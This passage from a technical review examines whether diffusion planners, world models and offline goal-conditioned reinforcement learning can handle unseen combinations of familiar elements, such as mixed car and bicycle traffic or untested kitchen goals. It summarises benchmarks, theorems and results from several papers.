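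We can also calculate how much probability the bound accounts for. At noise level t, suppose the step multiplies distances along M by a factor between Aₜ and Bₜ, and distances at right angles to M by a factor between A′ₜ and B′ₜ. Adding up the right side of the inequality over all states gives the product, over all steps, of

(Aₜ/Bₜ)^m · (A′ₜ/B′ₜ)^(d−m)

With 80 steps, a state of only ten numbers and every ratio equal to 0.99, the total probability is 0.03%, and the remaining 99.97% could be anywhere. With ratios of 0.9, the total is about 10⁻³⁷.

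The bound accounts for all the probability only if every ratio is 1. Each step then scales all distances along M equally, and all distances at right angles to M equally, so the model generates a single bell-shaped cloud of states. If traffic is either all cars or all bicycles, a model of it has to push apart noisy states between the two kinds while pulling together those of the same kind, so its ratios must fall below 1.

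The assumption about M also contains much of what the theorem is supposed to explain. With cars coded as 0 and bicycles as 1, the smallest flat surface through the two training arrangements, (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), is a line. The mixed arrangement (0, 0, 1, 1) is not on this line, and the nearest point that is, (½, ½, ½, ½), represents four vehicles that are each half car and half bicycle. A model that learned to contract towards the line would therefore move away from mixed traffic. The theorem needs contraction towards a larger surface that includes the mixed arrangements, but the training data don't indicate that surface.

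An earlier, weaker result in Duan's thesis is that a well-trained diffusion model can generate an unseen combination with non-zero probability. The same is true of nonsensical states, because Gaussian noise gives every state a positive density. Duan acknowledges that the probability can be extremely close to zero for states far from the training examples.

Even a model that concentrated on valid states might drive badly. The simulator provides the first state of every plan, including the mixture of cars and bicycles, so the planner's task is to choose an action. Waiting at the entrance and pulling out in front of a car both lead to plausible states, and the theorem does not establish which action is better.

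Duan and colleagues caution that their trained planner may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because it learns the embeddings and the denoising together. They consider a flat surface natural for positions in a maze, but not for more complex environments unless the elements are encoded well. Their case for the planner therefore depends on the experiments.

### When conditional diffusion models combine familiar parts

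Evidence from image generation also influenced the design. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa and colleagues (2023) trained conditional diffusion models to draw simple shapes of various colours and sizes. According to Duan and colleagues, the models first learned to draw combinations that differed from the training images in one property, and with more training they learned those that differed in several.

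They also cite a study by Aithal and colleagues (2024) in which diffusion models generated samples outside the training data by interpolating between separate clusters. This is weaker support for recombination, because mixed traffic requires the model to generate intact cars and bicycles in one scene. Interpolating halfway between the roundabout's cars and bicycles would instead produce a vehicle 3.5 metres long that travels at 14 m/s, which is neither.

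Scenes with several objects have proved harder than single shapes. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier successes involved single objects with continuous properties, which cover the possible combinations densely. They built a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes and withheld some of the 100 combinations of two properties, such as the colours of a sphere and a cube, while keeping every individual value in the training data. Their models received the two values through attention layers, much as the planner receives its latent vector.

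Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as Jeong and colleagues withheld more of them. Larger datasets helped but did not remove the problem. New colour pairs were the easiest, then new pairs of colour and number, then new pairs of colour and relative position. In a more realistic version, the models had to show two kinds of object that had never appeared together in training, and they often produced only one of them.

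In the hardest setting, 80 of the 100 combinations were missing, so each value still occurred with two values of the other property. The roundabout is more extreme because each kind of vehicle occurs only with its own kind, which is equivalent to leaving out 90 of the 100 combinations with ten kinds of object. A driving planner's task is easier in one respect, since it receives the current scene and only has to continue it.

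How a model receives its instructions can matter as much as the data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) trained models on images with one to three objects and asked them to draw more, at given locations. All the models had the same training images, and the first three in the table also had the same architecture. The table shows the number of objects up to which each model succeeded at least sometimes.

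| How the model receives the locations | Limit |
|---|---|
| A grid that marks every object | 7 |
| A grid that marks one randomly chosen object | 2 |
| A list of coordinates in random order | 3 |
| A grid that marks one object, in a network restricted to local information | 9 |
| A list of coordinates, in a network restricted to local information | 9 |

Bradley explains these results by the locality of the score. In a model with *local conditional scores*, the score at each pixel depends on only a few other pixels and a few relevant conditions, such as the nearest requested location. If each condition controls its own separate set of pixels, independently of the rest, then

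p(x | c₁, …, c_k) = p(x_rest) · p(x₁ | c₁) · … · p(x_k | c_k)

where x_j is the part of the image that condition c_j controls and x_rest is the background. Bradley proves that an image distribution has this form exactly when its scores are local in the matching way. The model with the full grid had such scores at high noise, when the rough layout of the image takes shape. The two failing models did not. Restricting the network to local information then rescued both of them, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

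A planner would need a similar structure to combine cars and bicycles reliably, but traffic only partly fits the formula because a car can get stuck behind a bicycle. The agent's own action may also depend on several vehicles at once. Bradley shows that approximate independence still gives approximately local scores, and that the approximation improves with noise. This might let a model determine the rough arrangement of a scene before handling interactions.

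Bradley also examined SDXL, a large commercial image generator. When a prompt assigned three animals different positions, the model rarely placed all three correctly, and each word influenced different parts of the image almost equally. Inside the network, concepts from different categories, such as animals and art styles, were more separate than concepts from the same category. But the difference was modest, and such separation is necessary but not sufficient for the local scores the theory describes.

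Conditioning can also help by dividing a problem into simpler ones. In *From Extrapolation to Generalization*, Bharthulwar, Keller and colleagues studied diffusion models trained on data that lack some symmetries, such as pictures without certain rotations. An unconditioned model has to satisfy the constraints for all rotations together. Giving it the rotation as an input splits the task into one problem per rotation, linked by a function that the network can extend to missing values. This reduced the error on missing symmetries by a factor of five to ten, and in a two-dimensional task the error stayed low even with a gap of 300 degrees.

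This result applies to an ordered quantity that varies smoothly. A missing angle is a new value of one factor, and a model can interpolate it from the angles on either side. There are no such intermediate cases between cars and bicycles, and swapping one for the other is not a symmetry of the traffic.

Combining conditions after training is riskier. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied models that learn a baseline and two single changes, then add their scores to generate both changes together:

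score of both = score of change 1 + score of change 2 − score of baseline

Classifier-free guidance also adds and subtracts scores in this way. The rule is exact for clean data if the two changes act independently, but the model has to evaluate each learned score where it had little training data.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The baseline has a variance of 1 in both directions. Two changes each raise the variance to 10 in a different direction, so combining them should give a variance of 10 in both. A typical point of the combination is about 3.2 from the centre in each direction. In the training data for either change, only about one point in 640 is that far out in the direction where the variance stayed at 1. The distance between the generated and the correct distribution was 0.11 with exact scores and 0.39 with scores learned from 10,000 examples. When the combination lay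 well within the training data, learned scores gave a distance of 0.07.

One correction generates many samples in parallel and repeatedly keeps those that seem to fit the combined distribution best. It works well with exact scores, but with learned scores and 256 samples it raised the distance from 0.39 to 2.82, because the selection favoured errors in the scores. Soiffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in images of rooms. When rooms with both a couch and a coffee table made up under 2% of the training images for each condition, the published samples never showed the two together and many were badly distorted. A couch and a painting, which occupy separate parts of a room, sometimes appeared together.

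These findings apply directly only to the roundabout planner's guidance step; outside that step, the planner receives all the vehicle kinds together. Soiffer and colleagues also found that separate models, each trained on one condition, combined conditions even less accurately than a single model trained on all of them. For the roundabout, this favours training one planner on both kinds of traffic over adding the scores of separate car and bicycle planners.

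## World models at unseen combinations of states and actions

A world model would let an agent compare actions in mixed traffic before taking one. This requires predicting the results of actions that the recorded driver did not take, but a model can fit expert data perfectly and still be unable to predict those results.

### Predictions that ignore the action

Suppose an expert driver always waits when another car is close to the entrance. A world model trained on these drives receives the scene and the action, and correctly predicts that the agent's car will stand still. It would fit the data just as well if it ignored the action and predicted a stationary car in every such scene. If a planner used such a model to evaluate entering at 16 m/s, it would still predict a stationary car and no crash.

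*AnyGoal*, the benchmark for world models that defines unseen combinations as a product of known values, expresses the problem as a formula. If T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of reaching state s′ after action a, and the recorded policy π takes a with probability π(a | s), the recorded next states follow

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

A model trained only on these records may learn T^π instead of T. If the expert takes just one action in each state, a model that always predicts the result of that action has no training error, and more expert drives would not reveal the mistake. Such a model ignores the action it is given, so it is no more useful than a model without an action input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that models without this input average over the behaviour in the data, which limits their use for planning.

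In the benchmark's block-pushing task, Push-T, the expert moves the agent towards the block whenever the two are far apart, so a model can learn that agents move towards blocks. That pattern no longer holds in the variant Avoid-T, where the agent has to keep away from the block.

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's prediction error falls when the model is given the action. It proves that this improvement cannot exceed the information that the action provides about the next state. For example, suppose a driver chooses between two actions that always lead to different states. The limit is 1 bit if the driver chooses each action half the time, 0.47 bits if the driver chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if the driver always chooses the same one.

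The limit in the theorem depends on the situations used for scoring, not on the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't quite establish Bateman and colleagues' conclusion that expert data limit what any model trained on them can express. Even a perfect model would score 0 in situations where the driver always acts the same way, so scores on expert data cannot distinguish it from a model that ignores the action. A model with the right structure might still learn the correct rule from expert data.

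### Four tasks and eight variants

The *AnyGoal* team trained models on recordings of four simulated tasks and tested them, without further training, on eight variants with the same physics.

| Base task | Variants without moving an object | Variants that require moving one |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap into the next room | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | None |
| Push-T: push a block to a target | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: put the block on the target, turned the opposite way; Antigoal: push the block from the target to a corner |
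| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot with a robot arm | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the target box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and put it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and carry it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the robot's hand without moving the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

Every factor in a variant had to pass the benchmark's checks on range, distance from the training average and density. The second check uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

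d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the training average and the matrix Σ describes how much the factor's coordinates vary and how they vary together. The threshold is the distance that 99% of training values stay within. The density check uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each training point and adds the curves up. All factors passed, the closest with 95.4% against a required 95%.

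The checks cover factors such as the cube's position and the angle of the robot's hand, but not the relation between the two. In Cube-Diagonal, the hand and the cube are each at familiar angles, but the grip is new. If predicting the cube's movement depends on the grip, this variant contains a new element, much as a car behind a bicycle is new if the elements are pairs of vehicles.

The benchmark also estimates the density of whole state-action vectors. A low overlap with the training data means the combinations are rare. However, each training point adds to its own density estimate. With up to 33 numbers per vector, this can raise the threshold so much that even new recordings of the base task would look unusual. The overlap scores would be easier to interpret next to a score for such recordings.

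The team tested five models that work from images. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model learn to compress images and predict the next compressed image. DINO-WM predicts in the same way but uses an existing image encoder, which it leaves unchanged. DriftWorld generates future images directly, and IRASim generates them with a diffusion model. Three further models received the true positions and angles instead of images, so their failures must come from predicting movement and not from misreading the scene.

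The planner used each model to evaluate 300 random action sequences of 25 steps. It kept the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, drew new sequences similar to them, and repeated this 30 times. It then carried out the whole final sequence before planning once more. Each goal was a situation that a recorded trajectory had reached 25 steps after the start.

### Free movement and contact

The table compares each variant with its base task. The errors are for predictions five steps ahead, and the range covers the three models with true states. The success rates are averages over those three models and over the five image models.

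| Variant | Error relative to base task, true states | Planning success, true states | Planning success, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No object to move* | | | |
| TR-Route | 0.01–1.03 | 100% → 100% | 91% → 83% |
| Avoid-T | 1.2–1.3 | 91% → 100% | 58% → 25% |
| Avoid-Peg | 0.08–1.5 | 72% → 87% | 40% → 49% |
| Cube-Hop | 0.06–30 | 25% → 77% | 41% → 45% |
| *An object to move* | | | |
| Stack-T | 70–476 | 91% → 64% | 58% → 28% |
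| Antigoal | 13–52 | 91% → 79% | 58% → 34% |
| Extract-Peg | 3.6–54 | 72% → 20% | 40% → 14% |
| Cube-Diagonal | 0.6–1,026 | 25% → 16% | 41% → 35% |

With true states, planning succeeded at least as often as in the base task whenever the agent only had to move freely, but less often whenever it had to move an object. The prediction error rose by one to three orders of magnitude in most of the contact tasks.

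The largest ratios look worse than they are because the errors on the base tasks were tiny. In Cube-Diagonal, one model's squared error rose 940-fold, from 0.000056 to 0.053. The generative model's error fell from 0.052 to 0.030, but only because its error on the base task was about 900 times the other model's.

Success rates have a different weakness, since some variants are easier or harder than the base task. In Cube-Hop, one model's prediction error rose 14-fold while its success rate rose from 30% to 95%. Many routes lead to the goal when the hand moves freely, so a planner can succeed despite inaccurate predictions. Extract-Peg may be harder to plan even with perfect predictions. Planning with the real simulator instead of the model would show how much of each change in success rate is due to the model.

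Models that work from images had further trouble in the Push-T variants:

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Antigoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 85% | 85% | 32% | 51% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 11% | 41% | 42% |
| DriftWorld | 43% | 0% | 19% | 14% |
| IRASim | 5% | 0% | 4% | 5% |

Avoid-T gives the clearest evidence that part of the difficulty lies in the images. Models given the true states learned from the same biased recordings and still succeeded almost every time, so the recordings alone do not force a model to ignore the action. A familiar agent position and a familiar block position can together produce an unfamiliar image, which the model may misread before it predicts anything.

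The Sensorimotor World Model was the only image model to keep its success rate in Avoid-T. It has the same basic architecture as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer the action from two successive compressed images, which makes it less likely to discard the action's effects. This may explain its success. Another possible explanation is that it receives one past image instead of three, which gives it less information about the expert's next move. The extra training did not help with contact, and in Stack-T the model did worse than LeWorldModel.

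Outside the Push-T variants, average success fell less for image models than for models with true states in both Extract-Peg and Cube-Diagonal. In the Cube base task, several image models beat every model with true states. *AnyGoal* suggests that a learned description of the scene can sometimes be easier to plan with than raw positions and angles.

Misreading new images also does not explain every drop in planning success. In TR-Route, only the agent's position varies, and each position is familiar, so the images are familiar. The image models' prediction errors stayed about the same or fell, yet three of the five models planned less successfully. A model can have a low average error and still blur the small differences between positions that a planner needs.

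### Changing only the action

To look for ignored actions directly, the team kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action a with alternatives a′, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal representation φ changed:

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

In Push-T, the alternatives were staying still and moving in each of eight directions. Sensitivity fell where the expert's behaviour was most uniform, such as on the approach to the block in Push-T. In the other tasks, the same happened near the gap between the rooms, while the arm carried the peg to the slot, and when the robot's hand was low over the table.

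This fits the idea that models learn the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions. But the team acknowledges that low sensitivity may be correct. Near a narrow gap, walls block some movements, so different actions can have the same result. Comparing the model's sensitivity with the simulator's at the same states would distinguish between the two explanations.

### When only the relevant inputs must be familiar

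The contrast between free movement and contact has a plausible explanation. *AnyGoal* divides situations into regimes, such as free movement and contact, and assumes that within a regime r each factor of the next state depends on only a few current factors:

z_k(next) = T_k,r(u_k)

Here z_k is factor k, and u_k contains only the state factors and parts of the action that affect z_k. A combination of state and action can then be new even though every u_k is familiar.

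The benchmark's proposition states when this is enough. The rules of the environment must stay the same, and the model must have learned which inputs matter and which regime applies. Each u_k in the test must also have occurred in training, in the same regime. If the model's largest error for factor k on its familiar inputs is ε_k, then its error at a new combination is at most

√(ε₁² + … + ε_K²)

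If an agent with nine possible movements shares a table of 100 squares with a block, there are about 90,000 combinations of agent position, block position and movement. While the two don't touch, the agent's next position depends only on its own position and movement, which gives 900 cases. The block stays where it is, which gives another 100 cases, one for each position. These 1,000 cases can cover all the combinations without contact. If the error in the predicted position is at most 3 millimetres for the agent and 4 millimetres for the block, the combined Euclidean error is at most 5 millimetres.

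Expert data can contain the 900 cases even if the agent always moves towards the block, because the block is sometimes to the left of a given square and sometimes to the right. A model that predicts movement from the agent's position and action will therefore generalise to Avoid-T, but one that guesses it from the block's position will not. Both fit the expert data, so low training error doesn't show which one a network has learned.

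Once the agent touches the block, the block's next position and angle depend on the point of contact, the direction of the push and the block's current angle. The recordings mostly contain pushes that bring the block closer to the target. Stack-T needs pushes that turn it the other way, so the recordings may lack some of the relevant inputs, in which case the proposition gives no guarantee.

The assumption about regimes is also stronger than it looks. Whether two objects touch depends on both their positions, so the model has to identify the regime of an unseen combination correctly before it can apply the simpler rules. The bound uses the largest error on familiar inputs, whereas training usually reduces the average error.

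On the roundabout, a car and a bicycle in different lanes move independently, like the agent and the block before they touch, so separate records of car and bicycle traffic can cover both movements. Those records still lack the case of a car behind a bicycle in the same lane. But if only the speed of the vehicle ahead matters, not its type, records of cars in a slow traffic jam could fill this gap.

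### Splicing recorded transitions

The same idea can produce new training data. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, start from the observation that objects which sometimes affect each other are independent most of the time. Billiard balls collide, but at a given moment most of them roll separately. The method, CoDA, exchanges independent parts between recorded transitions. Stitching joins recordings end to end, whereas CoDA combines them within a single step:

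1. It takes two recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and a next state.
2. For each transition, a function called a mask determines which parts of the state and action affect which parts of the next state.
3. It picks a part, or a group of parts, that is independent of the rest in both transitions.
4. It copies this part from the second transition into the first, including its next state.
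5. It applies the mask to the result. If the copied part is still independent, it keeps the new transition, and otherwise it discards it.

Recombining n recorded transitions, each with m independent parts, gives up to nᵐ combinations, so 1,000 transitions with three parts each give up to a billion. A part copied from one recording into another must follow the same rules in both. For example, a movement recorded on ice would be wrong on a dry floor.

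In most of the experiments, CoDA obtained the mask from a neural network trained to predict the next state, by checking which parts the network attended to. Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA offline on a version of Pong, whose three parts are the two paddles and the ball. The table shows the success rate of the same learning algorithm with different training data. MBPO adds data from a group of world models, and CoDA added three spliced transitions for every recorded one.

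| Recorded transitions | Recorded data only | With MBPO | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 40.9% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 82.7% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 87.8% |

In an online task with four moving objects, the same algorithm also learned faster with CoDA than without it. Using the mask's network to generate whole transitions worked poorly, so a network can be accurate enough to judge whether two things interact but not to predict how they move. Errors in the learned mask reduced performance, since a perfect mask worked better. None of these tasks withheld particular combinations, and the results mainly show that CoDA makes better use of limited data.

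CoDA could create mixed traffic by copying a bicycle from one drive into a scene of cars from another. The result is realistic if the bicycle has a lane to itself. But if it lands 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 24 m/s in the same lane, the spliced record would place the car 10 metres ahead of the bicycle one second later, as if the car had driven through it.

The check in step 5 is supposed to reject this transition. However, uniform traffic contains no examples of a car behind a bicycle, so a mask learned from it may be wrong in the cases where the check matters most. Even a perfect mask would remove every scene in which a bicycle holds up a car, and Q-learning would still need values for such scenes, because a car that starts 30 metres behind a bicycle is only 10 metres behind a second later.

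*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the method by exchanging only objects that the agent's action does not affect. In its example, a kitchen robot always opens the microwave before it slides open a cabinet in the recordings, so a robot trained on them may fail to open the cabinet when the microwave is closed. Copying a closed microwave into the cabinet recordings breaks this accidental link. The method assumes that objects rarely affect each other. It also omits the final check, because the check would use a learned measure on data unlike the data that measure was trained on, and so it accepts a few impossible transitions. This is reasonable in a kitchen, but on a roundabout the method would generate transitions in which cars drive through bicycles.

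### Generating new combinations with a model

CoDA can only exchange parts that are completely separate. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, replace copying with a world model so that parts can share inputs. The method has three steps:

1. It generates new states and actions in which each small group of factors that jointly determines part of the next state looks like a group from the recordings.
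2. It predicts the next state with a world model that uses only the relevant group for each part.
3. It trains an offline agent on the generated transitions, with or without the recorded ones.

The first step keeps the new combinations within the range where the second step should be accurate. Pitis and colleagues also prove that such a model can need far less data. A bound on the data an ordinary model needs grows with |S|²|A|, the number of states squared times the number of actions. For three objects with 100 possible states each and ten actions, this term is 10¹³. If the objects move independently, the corresponding term is 9 × (10¹³)^(1/3), or about 194,000.

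Training a value function directly on the recordings may not be enough, because a value can depend on all the factors even when each step depends on only a few, as in Guestrin and colleagues' factory example. The factored model only has to predict one step, and the agent then learns longer-term consequences from many steps generated by the model.

In a simple navigation task, the recorded trips ran either left to right or bottom to top, leaving the middle of the arena empty. The agent had to go diagonally from the bottom left to the top right. A TD3-BC agent, which imitates recorded actions while trying to increase their value, took 40 steps on average when trained on the recorded data and 21 with MoCoDA. An ordinary world model's squared error was nearly seven times as high on the states MoCoDA generated as on the recorded ones, while the factored model's error was less than 50% higher.

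A harder task tests unseen combinations more directly. A simulated robot uses a long hook to sweep two boxes across a tabletop. In every recording, it sweeps one box to one side and leaves the other in the middle. In the test, both boxes must end up on the same side. The table shows the average success rates of TD3-BC and BCQ, another method that stays close to the recorded actions. "Rebalanced" means the researchers made all generated pairs of box positions about equally common.

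| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced, ordinary world model | 15.3% | 26.0% |

The ordinary world model scored low even though it received the same generated states and actions, so the factored structure was essential. This is strong evidence that offline agents can handle an unseen combination when they have the right structure. But the researchers supplied that structure, including the objects and the rules for which factors affect which. They also used their knowledge that box positions matter for the task when rebalancing. Conservative Q-learning, which did well in the navigation task, failed with every dataset here.

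MoCoDA would solve only part of the roundabout problem. It could generate traffic with cars in one lane and bicycles in the other, but it would not put a car behind a bicycle, because the recordings contain no such pair. This limit is sensible because the model would have no basis for predicting what happens next.

### Hallucination and missing data

In large world models that generate video, such gaps can be hard to notice. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use the word "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but does not match what would really happen. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and distinguished three kinds:

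- The model misreads the current image. An unseen maze, for example, may come out with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- It largely ignores the action and behaves like an ordinary video generator.
- Its predictions drift into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

They detect the second kind by shuffling the actions between recordings. If the prediction error with shuffled actions is less than 1.1 times the normal error, they count the actions as ignored.

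To predict hallucinations without knowing the right answer, they measured how much a predicted image changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, how unstable the prediction is during generation, and how much it varies between random seeds. All three measures correlated with the quality of predictions on held-out recordings, with rank correlations of about 0.8 in absolute value. The measures scored 0.87 to 0.89 at distinguishing tasks with ignored actions from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.92 to 0.94 for impossible events, but the amount of movement in the scene alone scored 0.93, so the new measures added little there.

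Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data. One remedy is to sample every task equally often during training, since long games otherwise dominate. Continuing training this way raised the ratio used to detect ignored actions by 0.29 and improved predicted video by 0.88 decibels compared with repeating the last image.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes another form of reweighting, which adjusts for the actions by weighting each record by ν(a | x)/π_b(a | x), where ν is uniform over the available actions and π_b is the recorded policy. Like the importance weighting between towns, this fails for an action that the driver never took. The paper also points out that averaging more predictions for each action reduces random variation but not bias, so if a model ignores the action, averaging a thousand runs will still give the wrong outcome.

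When records are missing altogether, Hansen and Wang collect new ones. They use the model's own signs of hallucination to choose actions, and then continue training on the results. On ten new tasks, with 50 recordings for each, they obtained these planning scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Additional recordings | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
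| Actions chosen by signs of hallucination | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Adding poor data made planning worse than adding none. The targeted recordings led to planning scores close to those from the expert's recordings, and they didn't require an expert. However, each score averages only three attempts per task. Expert and human recordings gave the same planning score, but the model responded more strongly to actions after training on human play. The ten tasks are new environments, so these results concern new elements more than new combinations of familiar ones.

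Bateman and colleagues instead look for actions whose results make it easy to tell which action the agent took, especially in states with few records. In a simulated robot task, a world model trained on 500 recordings collected this way and 3,000 expert recordings predicted how the robot hand would respond to commands as accurately as one trained on 300,000 expert recordings.

Both methods need access to an environment, which a purely offline agent lacks. Either method could use Duan and colleagues' training simulator to record what happens when the agent pulls out in front of a car or stops among bicycles, which careful experts may never do. Planning in mixed traffic also requires that information, but the simulator could not show how a car behaves behind a bicycle.

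## Reaching goals that are unseen combinations

On the roundabout, the agent only has to cope with whatever vehicles it meets, but in other tasks an agent has to bring about an unseen combination itself. Suppose a robot has to leave a kitchen's three drawers open and its light on. The robot's recordings show how to open each drawer and how to switch on the light, but no recording ends with all four done.

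### Learning to reach a goal

Offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains an agent that receives a goal along with the current state. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this kind of learning, defines the aim as reaching any state in the dataset from any other in as few steps as possible. The dataset needs no rewards, because any recorded state can serve as a goal. If a recording shows an open drawer at some point, the actions before that point demonstrate how to open it.

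A value-based agent learns how far away each goal is. In one common version, the value of a goal g from a state s is V(s, g) = γᵈ, where d is the number of steps on the shortest route. With γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away has a value of 0.366, and one 200 steps away has 0.366², or 0.134.

Whichever method it uses, the agent trains only on goals that occur in the data, and many policies train on an even narrower set. Park and colleagues found that policies usually did better when their training goals came only from later in the same trajectory, even in tasks whose test goals required stitching. Success then depends on how the network happens to generalise to new pairs of state and goal, and they call this dependence unsatisfying.

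### Unfamiliar goals and unfamiliar states on the way

The kitchen has 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If every recording starts with the drawers closed and the light off, and includes at most two changes, the data contain 11 of them (one with no changes, four with one and six with two), and the other five are unseen.

For example, the goal of having two drawers open and the light on requires three changes. The robot can make each change from a state that occurs in the data, so only the goal is unfamiliar. It has to recognise which changes are still needed to reach a goal it never trained on.

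If the goal is to have all three drawers open and the light on, the robot also has to make the last change from an unseen state, in which three changes have already been made. An open drawer may block the arm's usual path to the switch, and no recording shows how to get round it, so the robot could fail even if it recognises the goal perfectly.

Researchers could test the second difficulty separately by starting the robot with everything open and on, and asking it to undo all four changes. The goal would then be familiar but the first states would not. (The recordings would also have to show how to close drawers.)

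### Button puzzles and cubes

OGBench includes a puzzle called Lights Out, in which pressing a button changes the colour of that button and its direct neighbours. A simulated robot arm has to press the buttons until they match a target pattern. The data come from a script that presses buttons at random.

The effect of a press doesn't depend on the rest of the board, so an agent could in principle learn it from a few examples. Choosing the presses is much harder. On a 3-by-3 board, one press in the middle changes five buttons, but changing only one corner button takes five presses. Two patterns that look almost identical can therefore be several presses apart, and a network that estimates this distance from appearance will choose badly.

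In the cube tasks, the arm has to move, stack or swap cubes on a table. The script for these recordings repeatedly moves a random cube somewhere else or onto another cube. Each task has five test pairs of start and goal, and the score is the share of attempts that reach the goal.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports the best recent results on the larger puzzles, using a method called DCRL. The table compares DCRL with the best of the six methods that Park and colleagues tested in 2024 and with SHARSA, a 2025 method that uses intermediate goals. SHARSA had the best average among the 13 other methods in Jeon and Lee's comparison.

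| Task | Best of six, 2024 | SHARSA, 2025 | DCRL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 buttons | 95% | – | – |
| 4 × 4 buttons | 26% | – | – |
| 4 × 5 buttons | 14% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 × 6 buttons | 12% | 55% | 87% |
| One cube | 68% | – | – |
| Two cubes | 40% | – | – |
| Three cubes | 4% | – | – |
| Four cubes | 0% | 74% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | – | 15% | 5% |

The last two columns come from much larger datasets, with 100 million transitions for four cubes and a billion for the other tasks. Even with more data, not every method solved the puzzles. Implicit Q-learning, trained on the same billion transitions, scored 20% and 17% on the two largest boards. An agent that always solved one of the five test goals and never the others would also score 20%.

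DCRL's advantage comes mostly from the order in which it learns. It halves a recorded trajectory repeatedly until each piece is a single step, then learns the values of short pieces before longer ones. A trajectory of 1,000 steps needs ten rounds of halving, whereas ordinary Q-learning may have to pass an estimate back through all 1,000 steps. A further training objective lets DCRL join pieces of different trajectories. On ten OGBench tasks, its average success rate was 68%, which fell to 39% without the halving and to 45% without the joining.

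These changes help with long routes. However, DCRL reached 93% in a giant maze with longer routes than the cube tasks, so Jeon and Lee conclude that something besides route length makes the cube tasks hard.

### Whether the test goals were in the data

The puzzle script excludes no pattern, so the recordings may contain the test goals. We can estimate how likely this is. The longest puzzle task takes about 800 steps and up to 24 presses, or roughly 33 steps per press. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one million transitions as the default for the 3-by-3 board, and *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses ten million for the 4-by-4 board. Together with Jeon and Lee's datasets, this gives the following averages:

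| Board | Possible patterns | Recorded transitions | Estimated visits per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 1 million | 59 |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 10 million | 4.6 |
| 4 × 5 | 1,048,576 | 1 billion | 29 |
| 4 × 6 | 16,777,216 | 1 billion | 1.8 |

If random pressing visits all patterns about equally often, the data contain almost every pattern on the 4-by-5 board and about 83% of those on the 4-by-6 board. Most test goals in the puzzles that DCRL solves therefore probably appear in the data, but the pairs of start and goal do not, because the largest board has about 280 trillion of them. The high puzzle scores are good evidence of stitching but weak evidence that DCRL can reach goals that are unseen combinations.

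The cube goals are more likely to be new. If the table had 100 places for a cube, and ignoring stacks, four cubes would have about 94 million arrangements and eight would have about 7.5 × 10¹⁵. At roughly 100 steps per move, the recordings contain about one million moves with four cubes and ten million with eight, so they can cover at most about 1% of the four-cube arrangements and one in 750 million of the eight-cube ones. This fits the lower scores, though eight cubes also require more moves and there are more cubes for the arm to knock over. A test that withheld particular arrangements of two cubes from the recordings would separate these causes better.

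The recordings also have to cover the small deviations that occur along the way. When Park and colleagues removed the random errors from a script that moved a single cube, the agent's success rate fell from 99% to 6%, even though the task involved no new combination of cubes.

### A kitchen goal missing from the data

*MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) tests a goal that is absent from the training data. A simulated robot has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on the bottom burner and switch on a light. The 563 recordings come from a kitchen with seven objects, and each recording completes the tasks for about four of them. There are 35 ways to choose four objects out of seven, and no recording completes the required four. The simulator's rewards confirm this, because it gives one point for each required object in its correct position and no recorded state earns more than three.

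Rafailov and colleagues call this task "partial". (D4RL, the collection of datasets from which it comes, uses the names "partial" and "mixed" the other way round, so scores from different papers may refer to different tasks.)

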